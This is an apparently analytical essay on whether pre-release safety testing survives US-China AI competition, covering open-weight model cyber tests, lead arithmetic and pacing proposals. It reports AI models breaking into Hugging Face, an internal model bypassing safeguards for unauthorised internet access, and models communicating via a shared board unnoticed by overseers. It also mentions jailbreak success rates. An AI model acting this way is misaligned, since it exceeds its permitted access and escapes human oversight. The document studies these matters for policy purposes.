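Foreign testers have supplied numbers that the Chinese companies mostly have not. The UK AI Security Institute ran the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. It did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, and neither model completed the institute's hardest range. In June the US Commerce Department had required a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5, but by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

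The result also raises doubts about Moonshot's decision to reduce Kimi's hacking abilities. The model may have been much stronger before the reduction, or the reduction may have been slight or affected skills that the ranges don't require. Moonshot could clarify this by publishing scores for both versions.

In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Jaeho Lee (2026) gave Zhipu's GLM 5.3 a task closer to real crime. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw, they publish the code change before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM 5.3 did this for six releases of the browser, which has more than 200 million users. It produced working attacks that needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. The test was controlled and harmed nobody, but ordinary criminals could afford such attacks.

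Safeguards have performed badly in tests too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. The center is part of a rival government and the models are now old, but bias in the test is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

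Chinese researchers are also finding problems. Thorbecke reports that a Shanghai safety laboratory linked to Fudan University examined five of the best open-weight models and found that the early ingredients of a loss of control are already present and measurable.

### Why open weights make early testing matter more

The filters that protect a closed model run on its developer's servers. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it without those filters and retrain it until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't monitor how people use the copies, suspend an abuser's account or recall the copies. Anthropic switched Fable off within hours of Lutnick's letter, but Moonshot could not switch off downloaded copies of Kimi.

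Testing before release is therefore the last chance to act on a bad result. Testers of a closed model can reasonably check whether its safeguards hold, but testers of an open model should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should find out what the model can do without them. One way is to train a copy not to refuse requests, as OpenAI had promised to do in its most demanding misuse test. Even that gives only a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later build better tools around the model than the testers had.

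A staged release gives a developer some time to respond to problems before the weights are public. Moonshot offered Kimi through its own servers on 23 October and released the weights 12 days later. It could have reacted to an alarming discovery in that time, but it had already promised a date for the weights. The British institute published its results on 8 December, 34 days after the weights came out.

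Open weights let outsiders test a model for as long as they like, with no usage cap or confidentiality agreement and no need for the developer's goodwill. METR and other evaluators lack this freedom with closed models. The British institute also lists private hosting, open collaboration and safety research among the benefits of open weights. But outsiders can only test the weights after release, when they can warn people about what they find but can no longer prevent anything.

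It is uncertain how much harm open models have done. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position after "Black October", a month of critical vulnerability disclosures that he saw as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But a disclosure can come from a defender as easily as an attacker, and closed models can find flaws too. The disclosures are a reason to measure a model's hacking ability before releasing its weights, but they don't prove that Chinese models were the cause.

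### Do chip controls leave less for testing?

American restrictions have made computing power scarce for Chinese laboratories, and Chan thinks they have slowed China's AI development in the near term. The restrictions have also spurred China to make its own chips, which took 41 percent of the Chinese market in 2025. Nvidia had previously held 90 percent or more for years. Chan's evidence is about chips and models, so the effect on safety has to be inferred from other evidence.

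Thorough testing means running a model thousands of times. A laboratory short of processors must take the computing power for this from training or from paying customers, and it will probably be tempted to cut the tests first. A company that thinks Washington is trying to hold it back may also feel more pressure to prove itself quickly. Both arguments are sensible, but neither has much evidence behind it, because no one has published figures for how Chinese laboratories divide their computing power.

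Several facts fit poorly with the idea that American pressure is the main cause. Companies published few safety reports over a period that began in 2021, before the October 2022 chip controls. The improvements of autumn 2026 came as the controls tightened. American laboratories have far more computing power, yet their evaluators also complain of short testing windows. Slower progress could even help, since in Gan's model it gives safety research more time to catch up.

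Comparing rich and poor companies would better test whether shortages drive neglect. If they do, Tencent and Alibaba should test more thoroughly than start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu. Tencent's 81-page card fits that prediction, but it is only one document, and big companies might also test more because they have more to lose from a scandal.

In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers will take up AI safety only if they see it as a domestic priority and not a foreign demand, as happened with climate change. Advice from companies that also lobby for chip controls is easy to dismiss as a foreign demand. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance), a November essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, Qing Yuan (2026) blamed export controls and falling trust for holding up work on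 joint risk assessment. A party journal has an incentive to blame Washington, but it is hard to see how two countries could examine each other's models while one is trying to deny the other chips.

### Control against speed

The Chinese argument about safety intensified in September 2026, after Dario Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI worldwide, with China's cooperation. Channing Lee reports that China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), the analyst Lian Jye Su says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies and sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

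Some of the resistance comes from confidence in the state. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. These measures might stop a system confined to Chinese data centres, but they would not stop copies abroad, and the weights of China's best-known models are on computers all over the world.

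Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition, thinks Americans are weighing safety against speed, while China is weighing control against speed. Americans use speed to mean how fast models improve, but in China it also includes how fast the economy adopts AI. The Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration mainly favour control, and the planning and industry ministries favour speed. Lee concedes that the division is imperfect, since the industry ministry helped write the rules on labelling AI content.

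Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued for control that month. He listed six kinds of AI risk and began with political security, warning that a convincing fake of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He recommended stronger party leadership, better monitoring and more home-grown technology, but no slowdown. Such priorities are hard to identify because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Lee also finds little in the army's published doctrine to suggest that the army wants restraint.

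Others in China sound much more like Amodei. Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, said in July that the risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) (The Risk of AI Replacing Humans and Causing Human Extinction Has Always Existed). Later that month, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?), on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. Zhong Yan criticized America's market-led approach for giving safety too little attention, and wanted guardrails on frontier models rather than a halt.

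Qing Yuan's essay in November went further. It argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. It also argued that traditional assessment methods can hardly predict what advanced agents will be able to do. Matt Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The essay may reflect the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it does not call for a slowdown.

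The party's desire for control may do more for safety than its essays do. Thorbecke points out that even officials who dismiss Western warnings have little reason to tolerate machines that nobody can command. That gives them a motive to test for loss of control, but a weaker one to test whether a model released worldwide could help someone attack a foreign hospital.

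## Would thorough testing cost the United States its lead?

China's best released models trail America's by only a few months, so Americans who want to stay ahead have reason to ask how much each week of testing would shrink the lead. Many officials consider nothing more important than keeping it. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

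### A lead that buys time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for prioritizing the US lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expects AI to take over AI research and compress years of progress into months. This would produce superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. Whoever had it first could set billions of automated scientists to work on weapons.

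Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress is very fast. He also argues that a dictatorship with that power could make itself permanent, because robot soldiers and police would never rebel.

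Aschenbrenner's argument about safety depends on the same forecast. He expects AI to be hardest to control during those months of rapid progress, when a developer might have to stop for six months or move much of its computing power to alignment. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it to do so, but one with a two-month lead would almost certainly race on for fear of its rival. He has little hope of a treaty, since either side could break out of it and win.

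Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case with more attention to repression. Authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers, and Anthropic fears that AI will make those enforcers unnecessary. It also argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview first, the Communist Party could have used the model to break into critical American infrastructure.

Anthropic wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It expects that in a close race, companies would release models without prudent safety measures and governments would hesitate to require them, so it sees a large lead as the remedy for neglected testing. To get that lead, it proposes tighter chip controls, faster adoption of AI in democracies, and action against Chinese companies that copy American models. None of these proposals requires less testing. Anthropic competes with the Chinese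 companies, so it would gain from the policies even if they made nobody safer.

### Speed for its own sake

President Trump wants the lead for other reasons. In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked for a slowdown, he told reporters at his resort in Ireland that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He called the industry's fears "a hoax" and said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). In 2025, he had cited competition with China to argue against state AI laws, warning that without one federal standard China would "easily catch us" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *Trump pushes for one federal AI rulebook*).

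David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a more careful argument. He suspected Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which an early leader seeks rules that will hold back newer rivals. He wrote that he would still support a laboratory's decision to slow down if its unreleased models frightened it, but that it should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that companies already have a selfish reason to be careful, because they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack.

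Sacks is right that any laboratory is already free to test for longer. His confidence in liability is less convincing for catastrophes, where firms may be unable to pay the damages, as Trout warned. A laboratory that slows down alone also loses ground to competitors that may be less careful.

One way to tell whether people want a lead for the sake of safety is to ask how much of it they would give up. Aschenbrenner would give up six months at a critical moment. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, when its models were at or near the front. Trump has not said how large a lead America would need before he accepted a delay, although the accord he signed in September shows that he doesn't oppose every precaution.

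Aschenbrenner's argument is also a poor fit for the present US lead. A six-month pause would last twice as long as a three-month lead, and would leave one month of a seven-month lead. If he is right about what safety will require, the United States first has to widen its lead. Even then, nothing would oblige a president or chief executive to use the lead for safety, and anyone who feared the rival enough would always prefer to keep it for later.

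### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers, the simplest of which is losing. At most one country can win, and if the United States races towards superintelligence, it could convince China, which does not yet seem to be racing, that it must do the same.

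The second danger is war. States that feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. Both also have reason to fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

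The third danger is losing control of AI, in which case neither country would win. Racing shortens the time available for alignment research, diverts money and staff from it, and makes the two countries less willing to work on it together. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks publicly. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone.

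Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such a system would be aligned. Their best objection is that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China not to act while the United States gains a lead decisive enough to impose safety rules on Beijing. China would have more reason to attack before the lead is complete the more decisive that lead would be.

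Their case is weaker on what to do about a rival that won't stop. They recommend that the United States share its solutions to alignment problems, as it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help if Chinese developers were willing to use the solutions, but it wouldn't restrain a developer that put speed first. Their view of China is also more convincing when applied to its government than to companies such as Zhipu.

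### How the race became an argument against rules

Some critics think the race is largely an American narrative. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have promoted almost all the talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Chinese leaders do talk about competition, and Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. But that doesn't disprove Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion, because a country can want the best AI industry without trying to build superintelligence first.

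*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how politicians and companies use the story of an AI race with China. Abiri calls their reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that moving a month faster helps national security more than any reduction in risk through oversight, so a country should win first and fix problems later. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security.

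Abiri finds that rivalry has also weakened AI regulation in China, though more narrowly. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and unrealistic demand for accuracy, but kept security assessments and controls on political content. Rivalry weakens international agreements too. The only binding promise Abiri finds in the declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain is to meet again.

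Appeals to competition with China do not always succeed. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation said the country would otherwise lose to China, and the House of Representatives passed the ban in 2025, but it never became law. Rules can also fail for other reasons, such as lobbying by companies that would oppose them even without a foreign rival. Abiri shows that people constantly use China as an argument against regulation, but not how many rules would exist if they could not use it.

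Abiri then tests three assumptions behind the Regulation Sacrifice: that a lead lasts, that rules slow developers down much, and that arriving first adds more security than rushing takes away. On the first, he reports that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one in a popular public ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On one older test, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. Old tests exaggerate how fast China caught up, but the lead was still only months long at the end of 2026. Abiri was therefore right that it is short, though it has lasted longer than one would expect from his figures.

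His evidence that rules need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. American regulators' median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months between 2012 and 2022. The reform charged drug companies fees to pay for reviewers, which is a useful precedent for AI, where too few people do the testing. But the same article includes a counterexample, in which Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed a compulsory assessment. Six months is as long as most estimates of America's whole lead, so the effect of testing on that lead depends heavily on how a government organises it.

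### A thousandth of the bill

In late 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of testing in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He considered California's and New York's proposals for the biggest developers, which include tests of whether a model can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons. He guessed that METR spent $5 million a year on similar work and Apollo Research $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1% or less to that cost.

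People who work at AI laboratories told Alexander that most of the cost would lie in complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a total ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that reveal their location. He started from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power, which the combined 2 percent cost would reduce to about 9.8 to one.

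Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. A 2 percent loss is about 0.0086 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 1.02), so on his scale it shortens the US lead by about three to six days.

The estimate depends heavily on his guess about training costs. If a model costs $2.5 billion to train, $25 million is 1 percent of that. The laboratory workers' tenfold adjustment raises the share to 10 percent, for a loss of 15 to 30 days. His guess about testing budgets matters less, because even METR's $71 million in new commitments would be less than 0.3 percent of $25 billion.

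A more serious problem is that Alexander counts delay as a percentage of a training bill. A company can pay for more testers and processors, but it can't recover eight weeks once a rival has used them. Those 56 days are about ten times the loss his figures imply. His argument is a good answer to people who think testing is too expensive, but not to people who think it takes too long.

Alexander's comparison with chip exports is more robust. He cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which calculates that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in new computing power to about two to one. By his own conversion, a fall from ten to one to two to one would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. He points out that some opponents of safety rules, including Sacks, also tried to loosen chip controls. Someone whose main concern was the lead would more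 naturally try to tighten them.

Some safety measures could also protect the lead. California's law requires large developers to describe how they keep unreleased models from being stolen or altered, and precautions that stop a model from getting out also help keep spies away from it. Chips that reveal their location would be harder to smuggle.

### Eight more weeks for every model

Suppose the American lead is between three and seven months (13 to 30 weeks), and that an American laboratory and its Chinese rival would each complete a new model every 26 weeks without added testing. The American laboratory then adds eight weeks of testing to each major model, while its rival adds none.

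Testing reduces the lead least if the laboratory delays only the release and starts training its next model on schedule while testers examine the finished one. Every model then reaches the public eight weeks later than it otherwise would, so the public lead shrinks once, from 13 weeks to 5 or from 30 to 22, and then holds steady. The laboratory's private lead does not change. The company bears a real commercial cost because it loses eight weeks of sales of each new model.

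If the laboratory also waits for testing to finish before training its next model, each model takes 34 weeks instead of 26, and the laboratory loses another eight weeks to its rival every time. A three-month lead is gone by the second model, after about 16 months, and a seven-month lead by the fourth, after about two and a half years.

These results change if the rival copies American models. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A rival that depends on distillation can't begin until it has access to the American model, so delaying the release delays the rival as well. Suppose the rival needs 13 weeks after each release to catch up. Eight weeks of extra testing would then extend the American laboratory's private lead, measured from when it finishes the model, from 13 weeks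 to 21.

Most rivals will do some of their own research and copy the rest. If testing delays each model by eight weeks, and a fraction f of that time also delays the rival, a starting lead of L weeks shrinks to L − 8(1 − f)k weeks after k models.

| Arrangement | Three-month lead | Seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Only release waits, no copying | Public lead falls once, to 5 weeks | Public lead falls once, to 22 weeks |
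| Training waits eight weeks, no copying (f = 0) | Gone by the second model | Gone by the fourth |
| Training waits eight weeks, half the delay passes on (f = 0.5) | Gone by the fourth | Gone by the eighth |
| Training waits eight weeks, rival can only copy (f = 1) | Never lost | Never lost |
| Training waits two weeks, no copying | Gone by the seventh | Gone by the fifteenth |

The last row describes a laboratory whose testers start on unfinished versions of the model and hold up training only for the final two weeks. Organising tests this way can therefore preserve a lead almost as well as a rival's dependence on copying does. A laboratory with a tiny safety team would find it harder, because it needs enough staff to run tests alongside training.

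Testing can reduce the US lead by more than the first row shows, for two reasons. First, a model that is too risky for the public may also be too risky for the company's own researchers to use, and keeping it from them slows work on the next model. Second, a spy can steal a model from the company's servers before its release, and eight more weeks of testing give him more time to try. Aschenbrenner warned that with stolen models and less caution, China could overtake the United States.

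The national lead belongs to whichever American laboratory is ahead, and several are close together. If one of them tests for eight more weeks, it loses customers, but the others may keep most of the national lead intact. If all of them wait, no American competitor gains, but the national lead shrinks by the amounts in the table. A common testing rule is therefore easiest on the companies but reduces the national lead most, which helps to explain why firms that want common rules meet resistance from officials who worry about China.

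### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about how decisive a short lead would be. If Aschenbrenner is right that a few months could settle the balance of power, then losing eight weeks per model is alarming. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power would take to protect its weapons. They also cite others who expect espionage to erase any advantage. Anthropic wants a large lead but expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. A country that falls a few weeks behind in such a contest can recover.

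The second disagreement is about how likely loss of control is and how much testing would reduce that danger. The enmity value e from Armstrong's model helps show what each side has to believe. It measures how bad losing to a rival is compared with a disaster. If extra testing lowers the chance of disaster by d but raises the rival's chance of winning by q, testing is worthwhile roughly when d is greater than q × e.

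If the delay makes a Chinese victory 5 percentage points more likely, testing has to cut the chance of disaster by at least 2.5 points to be worthwhile when e is 0.5, and by at least 5 points when e is 1. Someone who puts the total risk of disaster at 10 percent would therefore want tests that remove at least a quarter of it in the first case and half in the second. If they put the risk at 1 percent, they would reject testing in both cases, because even perfect tests could cut it by only 1 point. Trump says that robots "are not going to be taking over the world", so he would presumably put the risk even lower.

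In this example, a careless rival strengthens the hawks' case for staying ahead only slightly. If a Chinese victory carries its own 20 percent chance of disaster, losing is worse than e alone implies, and the 2.5 points become 3. The type of delay matters far more. If testing delays only the release, the private lead is unchanged and q is close to zero, so even a modest reduction in risk justifies the eight weeks. But q could be large if testing delays training.

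Tests that reveal little can't justify much delay under any of these assumptions, so people who think loss of control is likely should care as much about better tests as about longer ones.

The two sides also disagree about whether testing makes a model more useful to the state. Alexander argues that China hopes to win by putting slightly weaker models into factories, drones and government offices faster than America does. If so, an American lead in the laboratory is worth little until people trust the models enough to use them, and testing could build that trust sooner. A model that attacks outside computers without orders, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, could also start an international crisis if the military were running it.

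Testing a model does not restrict what it can do. An official might object that precautions make models less useful, as Anthropic's new filter did with Fable, but that is an effect of safeguards. A general who wants a model without safeguards has even more reason to find out beforehand what it will do. Nobody has published figures on whether longer testing by developers saves the military time later. The Pentagon could collect them, since it already evaluates each new Claude model itself and would know how often it sent one back because of a flaw.

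## Which arrangements could protect testing while the rivalry lasts?

A laboratory that spends extra weeks on testing falls furthest behind when nobody else has to wait, so proposals to protect testing differ mainly in how many competitors they bind. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each unilaterally delayed training. Both also wanted Congress to make rules for every American developer, and the US government had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

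### Six weeks without a training run

Anthropic's delay covers only pretraining, which it put off from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the next models needed "a higher standard of alignment and security" than the company then had. ABC News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

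Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used for his model of racing labs, estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, though he thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models while pretraining waits, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress.

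The delay gives safety staff time to prepare for the next model, which eases the pressure to neglect their work. But Anthropic said the delay was mainly for security and alignment, and it did not promise more time to test the model once it is finished. If the company rushes testing to make up the lost weeks, the delay could make testing worse.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a sham. Outsiders can't tell whether it was one without Anthropic's training schedule. The company's share price rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which may mean investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, but Nolan reports that rumours of a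 breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread that weekend, which could also explain the rise.

OpenAI's delay had a clearer cause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that in September OpenAI postponed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Two close competitors therefore delayed training within about three months of each other, though no law required it.

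But both companies were near the front, and Anthropic promises to delay only if it believes it is leading. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, explained why a cautious company might refuse to stop alone. Its leaders might think that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if they develop the technology quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. Stopping would then seem to make a good outcome less likely. But the leaders of every company can believe this about themselves, and they can't all be right.

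### A fortnight before a model helps to build the next one

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model in research on making later ones more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and lets an agency extend it.

Lifland's group estimated how much such waits would delay AI progress if developers applied them throughout a rapid takeoff. A 14-day wait would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide ranges. For the longer wait, the group also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

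The two-week wait may matter more for testing than for speed. Anthropic's internal models are usually ahead of its public ones, and a flaw in a model that writes the company's research code could spread to that model's successor. METR had about two weeks to test o3, so testers could learn something useful in that time. But Anthropic could observe the wait without testing the model. Anthropic also decides itself which models advance the frontier, and the wait as Lotz describes it does not stop staff from using a new model for other work.

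Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such practices, as part of his "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes how Anthropic uses recruits to spread good practices but thinks that its best practice is still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a leading laboratory may do more harm than good by drawing others into a capability race as well as a contest over safety. Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also raise standards, though with less influence, which weakens the argument that Anthropic has to lead.

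### What the laboratories want Congress to require

A national rule would remove the reward for skimping on testing, at least among American companies. OpenAI asked for one on 10 September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests: testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, and evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment. Amodei's proposals in November overlapped heavily with these. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and he wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing".

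Compulsory testing would free evaluators from depending on a developer's goodwill, because a company could not punish a licensed tester by withholding its next model. But if the law required an outside test without setting its length or the number of times testers could run the model, a company could comply by offering three days and a small number of runs. If Congress set a deadline that arrived before there were enough experienced testers, the tests would also be superficial.

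Amodei would let the government block the training and internal use of models as well as their public release, through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic experienced something close to that in June, when it had to switch off Fable. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of assessing risk is so immature. He would still rather have an official judge a product's dangers than leave that to the company that makes it.

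Both men also support embedded evaluators, outsiders who would have roughly the same access as employees and could check that safety controls work as described. Anthropic has begun working with some. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face show why this might help. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board, and that it noticed only after the break-in. A tester who received a finished model two weeks before launch would have had little chance of discovering this, but someone who could read the training records might have discovered it. OpenAI's own employees had that access and missed it, so embedded evaluators would also need time to investigate things nobody had asked them to check, and permission to report what they found.

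Amodei wants federal rules to leave other checks in place. He would let states go further in most areas and keep companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have followed the rules. That would discourage a company from doing only the minimum testing required, though liability works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt it.

### Reserving computing power, or rationing it

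Congress could also require each laboratory to devote at least a fixed share of its computing power to safety. Managers could then not turn down a safety team's requests whenever a rival released something new, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did with the Superalignment team. In Gan's model of racing labs, however, even a fivefold increase in the safety share left catastrophe more likely than not. Laboratories would also be tempted to relabel ordinary product work as safety.

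The AI Futures Project thinks that, for now, capping the computing power companies use for AI research and development would work better than Amodei's plan to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Inspectors enforcing a cap would not have to judge how dangerous each model was, which helps when models can recognise tests. They would still have to distinguish capability research from safety research and customer service, which all use the same chips. A cap would leave more time for testing but would not require anyone to do it.

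OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower scores are better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, and a model can't easily lower its score by behaving well. But developers improve models greatly after pretraining by teaching them to reason and use tools, which may not reduce perplexity at all. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore miss much of the progress that makes a model good at hacking.

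Pooling safety research would directly reduce the work each company has to do to test its models. If one company published a reliable way to detect deception, the others would not have to develop their own, and a small safety team could cover more. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes it easier for firms to show restraint. Testers would still have to keep some of their tests private so that developers could not train models to pass them.

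### May competitors agree to slow down?

Until Congress acts, companies that slow down together risk breaking competition law. An agreement to hold back better products can harm customers much as price-fixing does. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A week later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of having already made such an agreement, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

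Companies can react to one another's public announcements without agreeing to anything, but the lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to keep them from discussing release dates. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) want structured safety talks, but they called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

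In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such coordination needs special protection or whether existing principles can identify genuine, narrow safety cooperation. The answer probably depends on what the companies agree on. A promise not to launch before March restricts output, but a joint method for testing models does not. A law requiring every developer to test for eight weeks would avoid most of the difficulty, because no company would need another's agreement.

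In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). Antitrust law allows a company to slow down by itself. It mainly limits the offer that several chief executives prefer, which is to slow down if everyone else does.

### Who would benefit from the rules

The administration's complaint about a "moat" resembles David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition when it called for a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and wants Amodei to have less power over the outcome.

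The charge that safety rules protect the biggest companies applies to some rules more than others. Tests that cost $25 million would be a small expense for those companies but would add 10 percent to the cost of a $250 million training run, so requiring the same tests of everyone would favour the biggest companies. Congress could avoid this by exempting models well behind the frontier or by paying for smaller companies' tests. A waiting period that applied only to models ahead of the rest would help the leader's rivals by giving them time to catch up.

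A company's interest in a rule is a reason to let someone else write it, but does not make the rule bad. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's November essay, shows how much such proposals leave open. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared safety standards and limits on how far AI surpasses people, but also write that countries have "a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". The limits would therefore have to hold even as countries had more reason to exceed them.

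### From an employees' letter to a hotline

An American law would not stop Chinese developers from rushing, so campaigners also sought an agreement between the two countries. In the summer of 2026, an open letter associated with employees of frontier laboratories called for preparation for a possible slowdown in frontier AI development. The letter started a debate about when slowing down would be wise and whether to prepare for it at all. The Hugging Face break-in then alarmed many people who had been less worried.

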